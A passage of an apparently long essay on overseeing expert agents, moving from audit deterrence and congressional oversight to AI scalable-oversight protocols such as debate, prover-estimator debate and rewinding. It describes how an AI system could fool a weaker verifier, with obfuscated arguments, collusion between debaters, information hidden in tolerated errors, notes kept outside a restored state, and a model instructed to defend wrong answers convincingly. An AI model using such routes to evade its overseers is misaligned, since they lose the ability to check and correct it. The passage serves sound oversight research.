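If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 1,000, deterring the agent requires *p* × *d* to be at least 0.1, where *p* is the share of cases examined and *d* is the share of faults the auditor spots in them. An auditor who spots every fault can achieve this by examining 10 per cent of cases. One who spots only a fifth has to examine half, and one who spots fewer than a tenth can't deter the agent even by examining every case.

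| Share of faults the auditor spots | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 1,000 | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | No rate is enough | 100% |

Expertise and frequency can therefore substitute for each other only above a floor of *g*/*F*. Above that floor, the overseer can choose whichever is cheaper. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing half of all cases with the auditor who spots a fifth of faults costs less than auditing a tenth with the perfect auditor if each weaker audit costs less than a fifth as much.

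An auditor who sometimes accuses honest agents needs more skill than this. If the auditor finds fault with sound work a share *f* of the time, an honest agent can still be penalised, and the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*. With a penalty of 1,000, an auditor who spots 20 per cent of real faults but objects to 10 per cent of sound cases has to audit everything. If the agent knows what the auditor looks for, *d* is the chance of spotting the fault the agent chooses, which can be close to zero even if the auditor catches most faults of other kinds.

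A larger penalty lowers the floor, but a legislature gains little by fining an agency it funds. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) points out that committees can instead offer officials perks or embarrass them in public, and that senior administrators try hard to avoid embarrassment. Field studies of audits can measure how strongly such penalties influence behaviour.

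Fire alarms are attractive because they direct audits to faulty cases. If the people harmed report half of all faults, and the overseer investigates every report, an agent who breaks the rule faces a 50 per cent chance of an audit even if the overseer examines very few cases in total. Whoever investigates a complaint still needs enough skill to tell whether it is true.

### Paying to learn the truth

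In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed how an overseer should use checks that cost money, a problem he called costly state verification. For example, a lender may be unable to see how much a borrower's project has earned unless she pays to inspect it. If she has to decide in advance which reports will trigger an inspection, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and she inspects only when he reports that he can't pay it. A borrower who pays in full has no reason to misreport his earnings, because he owes the same amount whatever they were.

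The political scientist Jeffrey Banks brought auditing into the study of agency budgets in 1989. In his model, unlike Niskanen's, the legislature can pay for an audit before deciding on the agency's request, so it no longer has to choose between accepting the agency's figures and employing enough experts to recalculate all of them.

Townsend's inspections always reveal the truth, so *d* is 1. Ahmadzadeh's *Trust with Evidence* (2026) studies an overseer who can check only the evidence the agent has gathered. In one example, a visa officer must study each file to find out whether the applicant qualifies, and may also favour one decision regardless of the evidence. The immigration authority pays him a fixed wage and can audit his files, lighten his workload or dismiss him.

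The authority does best by checking less often as checks keep confirming that the officer has complied, and by eventually excusing him from some of the work. An officer who expects an easier job later has more to lose by cheating now, so the authority needs fewer checks. If his bias is strong compared with the effort of reading files, checks and lighter work aren't enough. An officer biased towards approval may then lose his job after approving many cases in a row that happened not to be checked, even if every decision was correct.

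Ahmadzadeh shows how an overseer could make fewer checks, but not how each check could require less skill. He assumes that a check reveals whether the officer did the work and, if so, what the officer found. An overseer who couldn't understand the file would have no basis for trusting the officer more after checking it.

### People who gain from a mistake don't complain

The economist Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, identified a bias in complaints. Applicants will object when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when an official wrongly grants them one. If officials make both mistakes equally often, complaints can reveal at most half of them.

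The effect on the officials may be worse. Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure that an applicant is ineligible. Her superiors investigate every complaint and check a tenth of approvals, and the penalty is the same for either kind of mistake. If she refuses, there is a 20 per cent chance that she is wrong, in which case the applicant complains and her superiors find the mistake. If she approves, she is probably wrong, but the chance that her superiors find out is only 8 per cent (a tenth of 80 per cent). She is therefore safer approving someone she believes is ineligible.

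Her superiors can correct this in several ways, all unattractive. They can check a quarter of approvals, which makes the two risks equal, or investigate only 40 per cent of complaints. They can also let her keep working on the file until she is at least 91 per cent sure, when refusing becomes the safer choice. People commonly dislike bureaucracies for unanswered complaints, needless checks and long delays, but Prendergast shows that each can be the best available response to the bias in complaints. Under one assumption about the cost of investigations, such an organisation investigates more cases but corrects fewer mistakes than it otherwise would.

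Prendergast's argument is mainly theoretical. His examples include a press report from 2000 that tax auditors had become timid after Congress increased its oversight of them. The report illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Whether complaints help depends mainly on whether the person complaining wants what the principal wants. In *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), feedback from clients improves decisions when clients and the principal want the same thing, but can make everyone worse off on balance when they don't. *Bureaucratic Responses* (Prendergast, 2016) argues that organisations providing free services will often ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

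One reply is to find someone who loses out from the undeserved favour. If an official awards a contract to the wrong company, a losing bidder has good reason to object. But when the cost of a mistake falls on taxpayers in general, no individual loses enough to complain, and the overseer has to check favourable decisions at random. People also don't complain about harm they don't notice, as with Wentworth's air-conditioner buyers.

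### Groups that can't raise the alarm

In regulation, the people on one side of a dispute are often much better organised than those on the other. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994), a comment on Lupia and McCubbins, gives examples such as producers and consumers, or polluters and the people who suffer from pollution. An organised group has the expertise to understand what an agency proposes, and a reputation to protect because it expects to make more requests. An unorganised group has to spend money to find out what the proposal would do, and has no reputation to lose. It will therefore raise fewer alarms, and legislators will have less reason to believe them.

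Bawn also thought Lupia and McCubbins had illustrated their model with the wrong kind of informant, one whose preferences lie between those of Congress and the agency. Interest groups are usually more extreme than either, because legislators have to satisfy mixed constituencies. However, Congress usually knows what these groups want. Its members are more likely to know how strict the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association would like air-quality standards to be than to know what the current standards achieve.

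Knowing this gives a legislator only limited help. If her ideal policy is 0.4 and the existing one is 0.7, a group that wants 0 will praise any proposal below 0.7, and a group that wants 1 will condemn it. She can infer from their disagreement which way the policy would move, but not whether the proposal is below 0.1, where it would be worse for her than the existing policy. To find out, she would need a penalty for lying or an independent check.

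Extreme informants can also raise so many alarms that the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon describe this problem in the American courts in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021). A judge on an appeals panel can dissent to warn the Supreme Court that her colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If her views are too extreme, she will dissent over deviations that the Supreme Court doesn't consider worth correcting, and the Court may learn to ignore her.

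Cameron and Gordon also apply the idea to elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to expose an incumbent's failings. They conclude that challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can verify the accusations with almost no effort, since incumbents can otherwise dismiss them as fake. Fire alarms are therefore less of a substitute for expertise than McCubbins and Schwartz suggested, because someone the voters trust must be able to check the facts.

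Legislatures can make it easier to complain. US environmental laws such as the Endangered Species Act let citizens challenge agencies over damage to wildlife, and some agencies have set up offices to help pay for consumers' legal challenges. But Bawn notes that Congress can use these arrangements to favour the interests it wants to help. The groups that can complain most easily may therefore be the ones legislators already wanted to hear from.

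Someone in the legislature must also act on the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew far less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that allow them to. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, whom Magazinnik contrasts with McCubbins and Schwartz, argues that agencies adapt to the procedures Congress imposes and often have the advantage of moving first.

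### Many overseers and too little oversight

Lupia and McCubbins treat the legislature as a single person who weighs the cost of oversight against its benefit. Gailmard studies several committees overseeing the same agency. The agency carries out a project, and the committees can see the total cost but not how much of it the agency could have avoided. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the avoidable amount, and all of them learn the result.

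Suppose two committees would each gain $1 million from knowing the answer, and an audit costs $600,000 and succeeds half the time. The audit would be worth $500,000 to each committee, so together they should pay for it, but neither will do so alone. Gailmard's committees want the same thing from the agency, but they audit too little because each would rather leave the expense to the other.

He also shows that better auditing can make matters worse. Suppose an audit costs only $245,000. If one committee is already paying for an audit, a second raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth $250,000 to the committee that buys it, so both pay. Now suppose the auditors improve and succeed 60 per cent of the time. A second audit would raise the chance from 60 to 84 per cent, which is worth only $240,000, so just one committee pays. The chance of learning the answer falls from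 75 to 60 per cent, and the committees' combined gain, net of audit costs, falls from $1.01 million to $955,000. An overseer who invests in expertise may therefore need to keep her colleagues from checking less in response.

Legislators engage in oversight partly because they benefit from it personally. Gailmard accounts for the publicity a committee gets from attacking waste, which it doesn't have to share. For some costs and benefits, the committees in his model do the right amount of auditing. McCubbins and Schwartz would add that complaints take very little of legislators' time or resources. But legislators still have to spend time investigating complaints, and Gailmard's argument applies to any oversight that uses their time or resources.

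Gailmard's result conflicts with Lupia and McCubbins's account of the United States. They see its many committees as a strength because rivals can verify one another's claims, whereas Gailmard expects overlapping committees to leave the work to one another. Clinton et al. (2014) found that when more committees oversee an agency, Congress has less influence than the president over the agency's policy. This finding favours Gailmard's view, but the study measured influence, not how much legislators learn, and committees with conflicting aims could produce the same pattern.

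Other research suggests that the problem is less severe than the theory implies. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, reports that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, considers Congress poorly designed for oversight but finds that its oversight still has a significant effect on agencies. Both findings count against the old charge that Congress neglects oversight, but they don't establish that it does enough, because a committee can hold many hearings and still leave the expensive investigations to others.

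A legislature can also take the choice away from its committees by giving the job to one office, as the statute requiring GAO to review major weapons every year does. Audits that deter everyone find nothing, which makes them look like an easy place to save money, and the statute also guards against such cuts. Members still have to read GAO's reviews and act on them, and each can leave that to the others.

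## The case for protocols that let a weak verifier check a strong prover

People who hold the third position think an overseer can sometimes check an agent's work without matching its expertise or judging its motives. In the protocols they take from complexity theory, the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie whenever that helps. A protocol is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, no matter what the prover does. It is complete if the verifier rarely rejects a true claim from a prover that follows the protocol.

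### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) in the ordinary way takes about 2*n*³ additions and multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without computing it.

Suppose a prover supplies a matrix *C* and claims that *AB* = *C*. The verifier flips a coin *n* times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. She computes *A*(*Br*) and compares it with *Cr*. If the claim is true, the two always match, so a mismatch proves the claim false.

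For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer *C* has 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. The list (1, 1) also exposes it, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes a proof that a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. With all the other coin flips fixed, changing the *k*th flip from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of *Dr* by *D*<sub>jk</sub>, so that entry cannot be zero both times. At least one of the two equally likely values of the flip therefore exposes the error.

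A wrong matrix has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds with fresh coin flips each time. Each round takes about 6*n*² operations. For *n* = 10,000, the 20 rounds take about 12 billion operations, while ordinary multiplication takes 2 trillion. The saving is smaller compared with faster methods of multiplying large matrices.

A prover who knows Freivalds' test can't exploit it the way an agent can exploit an auditor's habits, because the test catches every wrong matrix with probability at least 1/2. This guarantee requires the prover to hand over *C* before the verifier picks the random vector *r*. If he knew that *r* would be (1, 1), he could add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from the other entry in the same row, and the errors would cancel.

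### What random sampling misses

A verifier could instead examine a random sample of items. If 5 per cent of a large collection is faulty, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, because the chance that all 59 items are sound is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the collection.

Sampling works badly when faults are rare. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the share of items checked, so the verifier must check 950 items to have a 95 per cent chance. If only one of the 2,000 entries in a warship estimate contains an error that matters, an auditor who traces 50 entries has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding it.

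The same is true of a single wrong entry in a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix. A verifier who recomputed entries one at a time would need to recompute 95 million, which is almost as much work as multiplying the matrices. Freivalds' test finds the error with little computation because the verifier samples coin-flip lists instead of entries. The test uses each list to add up entries from across the matrix, so one wrong entry affects the result for half of all possible lists.

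### Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs

Interactive proofs, introduced in 1985, extend this idea to much harder claims. The verifier asks a series of random questions, and each answer commits the prover to something the verifier can test later. The best-known method turns the claim into one about polynomials, expressions such as 2*x* + 3*xy*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A false polynomial therefore differs from the true one almost everywhere, and the verifier will probably detect the difference by checking a random point.

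Suppose a prover claims that 2*x* + 3*xy* adds up to 9 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1, when the true total is 7.

1. The verifier asks for the total over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 7*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, which would give the prover away. He sends 7*x* + 1, whose values add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 71 and the true one gives 70, so he now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum.
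3. She asks for the original expression with *x* = 10, as a formula in *y*. The true answer is 20 + 30*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 70. The prover needs 71, so he sends 21 + 29*y*.
4. She picks a random value for *y*, say 4. The prover's formula gives 137. She works out 2*x* + 3*xy* herself, gets 140 and rejects the claim.

The verifier would have missed the false total if she had picked *y* = 1, where the prover's last formula happens to be right. She could have added up the four terms herself, but with 100 variables the sum has more than 10<sup>30</sup> terms, while the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the polynomial has degree 3 in each variable and she picks from about a billion values, the probability that she accepts a false total is below one in three million.

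Adi Shamir used a method of this kind to prove that IP = PSPACE in a 1992 paper. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One PSPACE problem is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

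In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes out the whole proof first, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen parts of it. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, states that for any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, a prover can encode a solution so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of detecting a false one. An ordinary proof can have a single bad step in a million lines, but the encoding makes any false proof fail a fixed share of the possible checks. If that share were 10 per cent, 29 random checks would expose a false proof of any length with 95 per cent probability.

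Both theorems need a claim with an exact mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract. Nobody can write a formula for whether a clause is acceptable, so a computer has to ask a person and use the answer. Computer scientists call a source that answers questions without revealing how an "oracle". Neither theorem holds in general when a computation consults an oracle. If a contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 of its clauses are, the verifier again has to look for one fault among 1,000, because the prover has no formula for human judgement that would make the fault show up in many places.

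### Debate between AI systems

One way to deal with black boxes is to add a second prover. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge and rewarding only the winner. This resembles Lupia and McCubbins's advice to encourage competition between informants with opposed interests, but in debate the overseer creates the opposition.

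A judge can settle a long dispute because the debaters keep narrowing it. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000, but suppose that one system, Alice, says there are 169. She must also say how many are below 500, which commits her to a figure for each half. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. The other system, Bob, picks a half with a false figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits, they disagree only about whether a single number, such as 961, is prime. The judge can check that herself, since 961 is 31 × 31. A dispute about how many primes there are up to 2<sup>100</sup> would need only 100 splits.

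Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE. A judge who sees only one system's argument and cannot question the system can check only claims with short proofs. Interactive proofs are as powerful as debate by this measure, but debate still works when the judge is a black box.

The theorem assumes that Bob can always find the false half, so it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented the theorem only as an analogy. Their practical case depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They said researchers would have to test this claim in each setting, and later experiments with judges have begun to do so.

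### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from their trials of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it, according to BlueDot Narrated's recording of the post.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to make progress on factoring the number, which may be far beyond his ability. Alice may not know which claim is false either.

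The judge then has no good rule to follow. If she rules against Bob whenever he can't locate an error, dishonest debaters can win with arguments like Alice's. If she rejects long arguments that nobody has fully checked, honest debaters will lose even when their arguments are sound. In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but most disputed claims have no such test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids part of the problem. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The verifier can also question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work.

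Another version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as badly designed. She states a 75 per cent probability that a human rater would agree with her. If Bob objects, the verifier asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.

The sensitivity *K* limits how much the final answer can depend on the individual judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points. The number of ratings grows with *K*², so the protocol saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. A contract in which every clause matters can have a *K* as large as the number of clauses. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol needs about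 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in proofs like this one are usually much larger than necessary, but somebody would have to design a version that needs fewer ratings and show that it works.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires reasoning that a patient person could check in full. Alice's argument about the 600-digit number doesn't qualify, because checking every possible factor would take longer than anyone has. Many other true claims may have no short proof.

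*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can put every claim at 99.9 per cent, which fits his knowledge that one of the 1,000 is false. If Alice doesn't know which one it is, she can't reliably do better than his estimates, so hiding the error no longer helps her.

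This protocol assumes stability, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Long arguments can easily violate this assumption. If 1,000 independent claims each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 37 per cent, but if each has a 99.99 per cent chance, it is 90 per cent. The researchers' summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, a debater still gains no advantage from dishonesty, but an honest debater may be unable to establish a true conclusion. The protocol therefore handles the dishonest use of obfuscated arguments better than the judge's other difficulty, which is that some sound arguments are too long and delicate for her to accept.

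### Doing without an honest debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which argues for the truth. Defenders of debate can reply that they don't assume either system has good character, only that telling the truth is the best way to win. But an overseer who distrusts all her AI systems has reason to worry that training hasn't produced a debater that tells the truth in order to win, or that the two systems would rather help each other than compete.

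Chen and colleagues therefore returned to a single prover. Other researchers had proved in 2025 that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation that consults a black box, so Chen's group looked for narrower cases. They focused mainly on robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. A prover defending a false result has to misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so the verifier can catch the prover with a modest number of spot checks.

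*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) makes this kind of checking more efficient by using a power that overseers have over software but not over people. A verifier who controls the computer can save an AI system's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which the system answers with no memory of the first.

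Their protocol has three main steps:

1. The AI system computes a result and a full record of how it got there, including every human judgement it relied on. It puts the record into an error-correcting code, in which any two different records differ in many places.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the encoded record to test whether it is consistent, and restores the saved state before each reading. The system can't adjust one answer to fit another, so it might as well have written the whole record down in advance.
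3. She picks some of the recorded judgements at random, recovers them from the code, and asks real people the same questions.

Guan and colleagues proved that an honest prover always passes, and that a cheating one passes with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Repeated runs can make that probability as small as the verifier likes. If the result can withstand changes to a fraction *ε* of the judgements, one run needs real people to make about 1.8/*ε* of them, or 36 when *ε* is 5 per cent. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's work grows roughly with the lengths of the question and the answer rather than the length of the computation. The honest prover's work is proportional to that of the original computation. The proof uses no cryptography, so it holds even if the prover can break codes.

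The protocol fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An agent with internet access has many such places, though a model running alone on the verifier's machine may have none.

Robustness is a more serious restriction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts as their example partly because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but a contract that sensitive to small changes isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't work for a contract in which every clause matters. If 100 people judge each of 1,000 clauses, changing 51 of the 100,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the whole contract. That makes *ε* about 0.05 per cent, so a single run would need about 3,600 judgements, whereas asking one person about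 each clause takes only 1,000.

Guan and colleagues also tested the protocol on a majority vote. Their black box was a simple program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computation asked whether most of up to 67 million such guesses favoured a given digit. The verifier consulted the black box about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. On the largest cases, the verifier needed about an eighth of the time of direct computation, although the prover needed about 60 times as long.

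The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task requires it. The researchers acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. They had also selected 50 images on which the vote was robust. The protocol would be more useful for computations that process the answers further, or that use early answers to choose later questions, as long as a few wrong answers don't change the result.

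### When the person checking makes mistakes

All these protocols assume that whoever performs a check does it correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person reviews an AI system's claim over a series of rounds, accepting it after enough checks pass and rejecting it at the first failure.

Let *q* be the most that a false claim's chance of passing a correctly performed check can be, let *c* be the least chance that the person performs the check correctly, and let *a* be the least chance that an honest system gives her what she needs for it. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most

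1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

After *n* rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most this figure to the power *n*, and the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (*ac*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The rounds don't have to be independent, provided the limits on *q*, *c* and *a* hold in each round whatever happened in earlier rounds.

For Freivalds' test *q* is 1/2. If the AI system always answers properly, so that *a* is 1, the guarantees are:

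| Rounds | Person correct 99% of the time: false claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Person correct 90% of the time: false claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 90% | 0.25% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 82% | 0.0006% | 12% |

Human error harms completeness much more than soundness, because more rounds can make up for the lost soundness. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time may reject nearly nine out of ten true claims over 20 rounds, since one mistake is enough to reject a claim. This is the worst case. A sensible reviewer would repeat a failed calculation before rejecting a claim, but the protocol would need a new analysis to allow for that.

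Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person has to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and reject at most 10 per cent of true ones. Five rounds of Freivalds' test on 20-by-20 matrices meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices directly does not, because the person would make a mistake up to 6.2 per cent of the time. But they assumed these error rates instead of measuring them. Direct multiplication also meets both targets if they halve the figure they assumed for how demanding it is.

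Small checks can also be too weak. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and checks them at random with 90 per cent accuracy. She needs 332 passed checks before the chance of accepting a faulty schedule falls below 5 per cent. If she spends four checks in every five on her own suspicions, she needs 1,663 in total, because only the random checks count towards that guarantee. Checking all 100 requirements once would be simpler.

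The researchers also ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and a weaker or different one questioned it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93.5 per cent of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted its first answer unchanged, and 51.1 per cent of the time when Haiku did not. A pair of GPT models gave a similar result. For a pair of Gemini models, the difference was only 6.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

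On 513 harder questions, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's false first answers and only 25 per cent of its true ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with answers from GPT-5.5, accepting 37 per cent of the false ones and 74 per cent of the true ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, it fooled Haiku 6 per cent of the time. This rose to 9 per cent when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing.

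These results are better evidence about questioning without a protocol than about the theorems, which they don't test. Questioning worked when the verifier could follow the subject and sometimes failed when it couldn't. The questioning models chose their own challenges, so there was no known limit on how often a false answer would pass, and no people took part.

### What every protocol assumes

Each of these guarantees applies to a precisely stated claim, and someone has to check that it is the right claim, as in the Golden Dome dispute. Freivalds' test can check that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, but not that *A* and *B* contain the right data. The verifier also needs her own reliable copy of the inputs, because a prover who can alter them can make a false claim pass.

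The verifier's random choices must be unpredictable, and she must make them after the prover has committed himself. Every protocol also ends with a check that she, or someone she trusts, must perform with a known error rate. This check is arithmetic for a matrix but a judgement about a clause for a contract, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when such judgements are systematically wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how reliably people would carry out the checks in their model.

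Their guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If each review has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, a prover who submits 20 different false claims has up to a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the reviews are independent. An overseer who lets an AI system revise and resubmit rejected work therefore needs a stricter limit for each review.

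The unrelated information that a debater can pass on while winning also adds up. Holland and colleagues showed that, in the debate protocol for people who disagree, Alice can hide this information in the small errors that the protocol tolerates in her probabilities. The amount in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

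## When checking is cheaper than doing, and when it is not

The three positions differ first on how much skill and effort it takes to check expert work compared with doing it. If checking usually takes far less, an overseer can safely know less than the agent. If it takes about as much, she must match the agent's expertise or lose control of some results. Wentworth and Christiano argued about this directly in 2022, and their dispute over air conditioners was partly about it too.

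### Wentworth's counterexample

People who think checking is easier than doing often have complexity theory in mind. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku quickly, but filling in a very large one may take an impractically long time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. At the start of December 2026, nobody had proved or disproved this.

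Wentworth objected that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture has little bearing on work in general. His counterexample was the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

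The example is sound, but its two tasks are unequal. The writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to be right about every program that anyone might submit. If the program just printed "hello", the checker would see at once that it halts. Checking becomes hard when someone else chooses what to check, particularly if that person wants to fool the checker. In the discussion, Wentworth likewise expected checking to be harder than producing mainly when there is an adversary.

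His example also shows a weakness in replication. If a question has one right answer, checking never has to take more work than solving, because an equally able overseer can solve it herself and compare answers. But infinitely many programs halt, so if she writes her own, it will differ from the agent's, and she can't tell from the difference whether the agent's program is any good. The same is true of legal contracts, bridge designs and most other open-ended work.

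### Rejecting whatever isn't clearly good

Christiano replied that most people's intuitions come from ordinary life rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the overseer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if someone submits a program that halts only when it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

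In the terms used for proofs, this overseer keeps her procedure sound by making it less complete, so she will reject some good work. That is a small loss if the agent can easily produce something better, but a much larger one when the best available answer is long, delicate or unfamiliar, as some true arguments in debate are.

Wentworth also objected that an agent who wants to deceive the overseer will look for work that seems clearly good but isn't. She then never sees a reason to ask him to try again, so being able to ask doesn't help. Christiano's rule is therefore only as reliable as the overseer's sense of what is obvious. That sense is very reliable for a pile of sand, but nobody knows how reliable it would be for a plan written by someone much cleverer than she is.

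Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how much an overseer needs to catch. Wentworth thought reviewing seemed easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. He argued that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. This is deterrence, which works when the agent has something to lose and the overseer can survive the failures she misses, but it doesn't protect her from a single irreversible failure.

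### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Christiano conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, because an attacker can hide one in a single place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody correctly points to it, and that overseers will have AI systems to point flaws out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose competitors write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and thought lay people could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. He asked for an example of a real vulnerability that was very hard to confirm.

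Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, illustrates both parts of his point. Bash is a program that runs typed commands on most Linux computers. The flaw dated from 1989, but nobody reported it publicly until 2014, after which anyone could confirm it by typing one line.

Another commenter noticed a gap in the argument. Suppose an AI system points out a flaw, the overseer fixes it, and they repeat this until the system reports no more flaws. The overseer has confirmed each reported flaw, but her only evidence that the program is now safe is that the system has stopped reporting them. Bash's users had similar evidence for 25 years, while the program contained a security flaw that no one had reported.

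Two reviewers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by working separately and comparing what they find. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60 per cent. If the second reviewer found 60 per cent of all flaws, there are about 25 in total. The two have found 23 between them, so about two are left. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and a flaw that someone has hidden well enough to escape both reviewers doesn't affect either count.

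Confirming a flaw isn't always easy either. In Barnes and Christiano's trials of debate, honest debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Someone who finds a security hole in a program can prove it by breaking in. A flaw in an argument can't be demonstrated this way, so Christiano's evidence from software covers the case where flaws are easier to confirm.

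### Would anyone notice being fooled?

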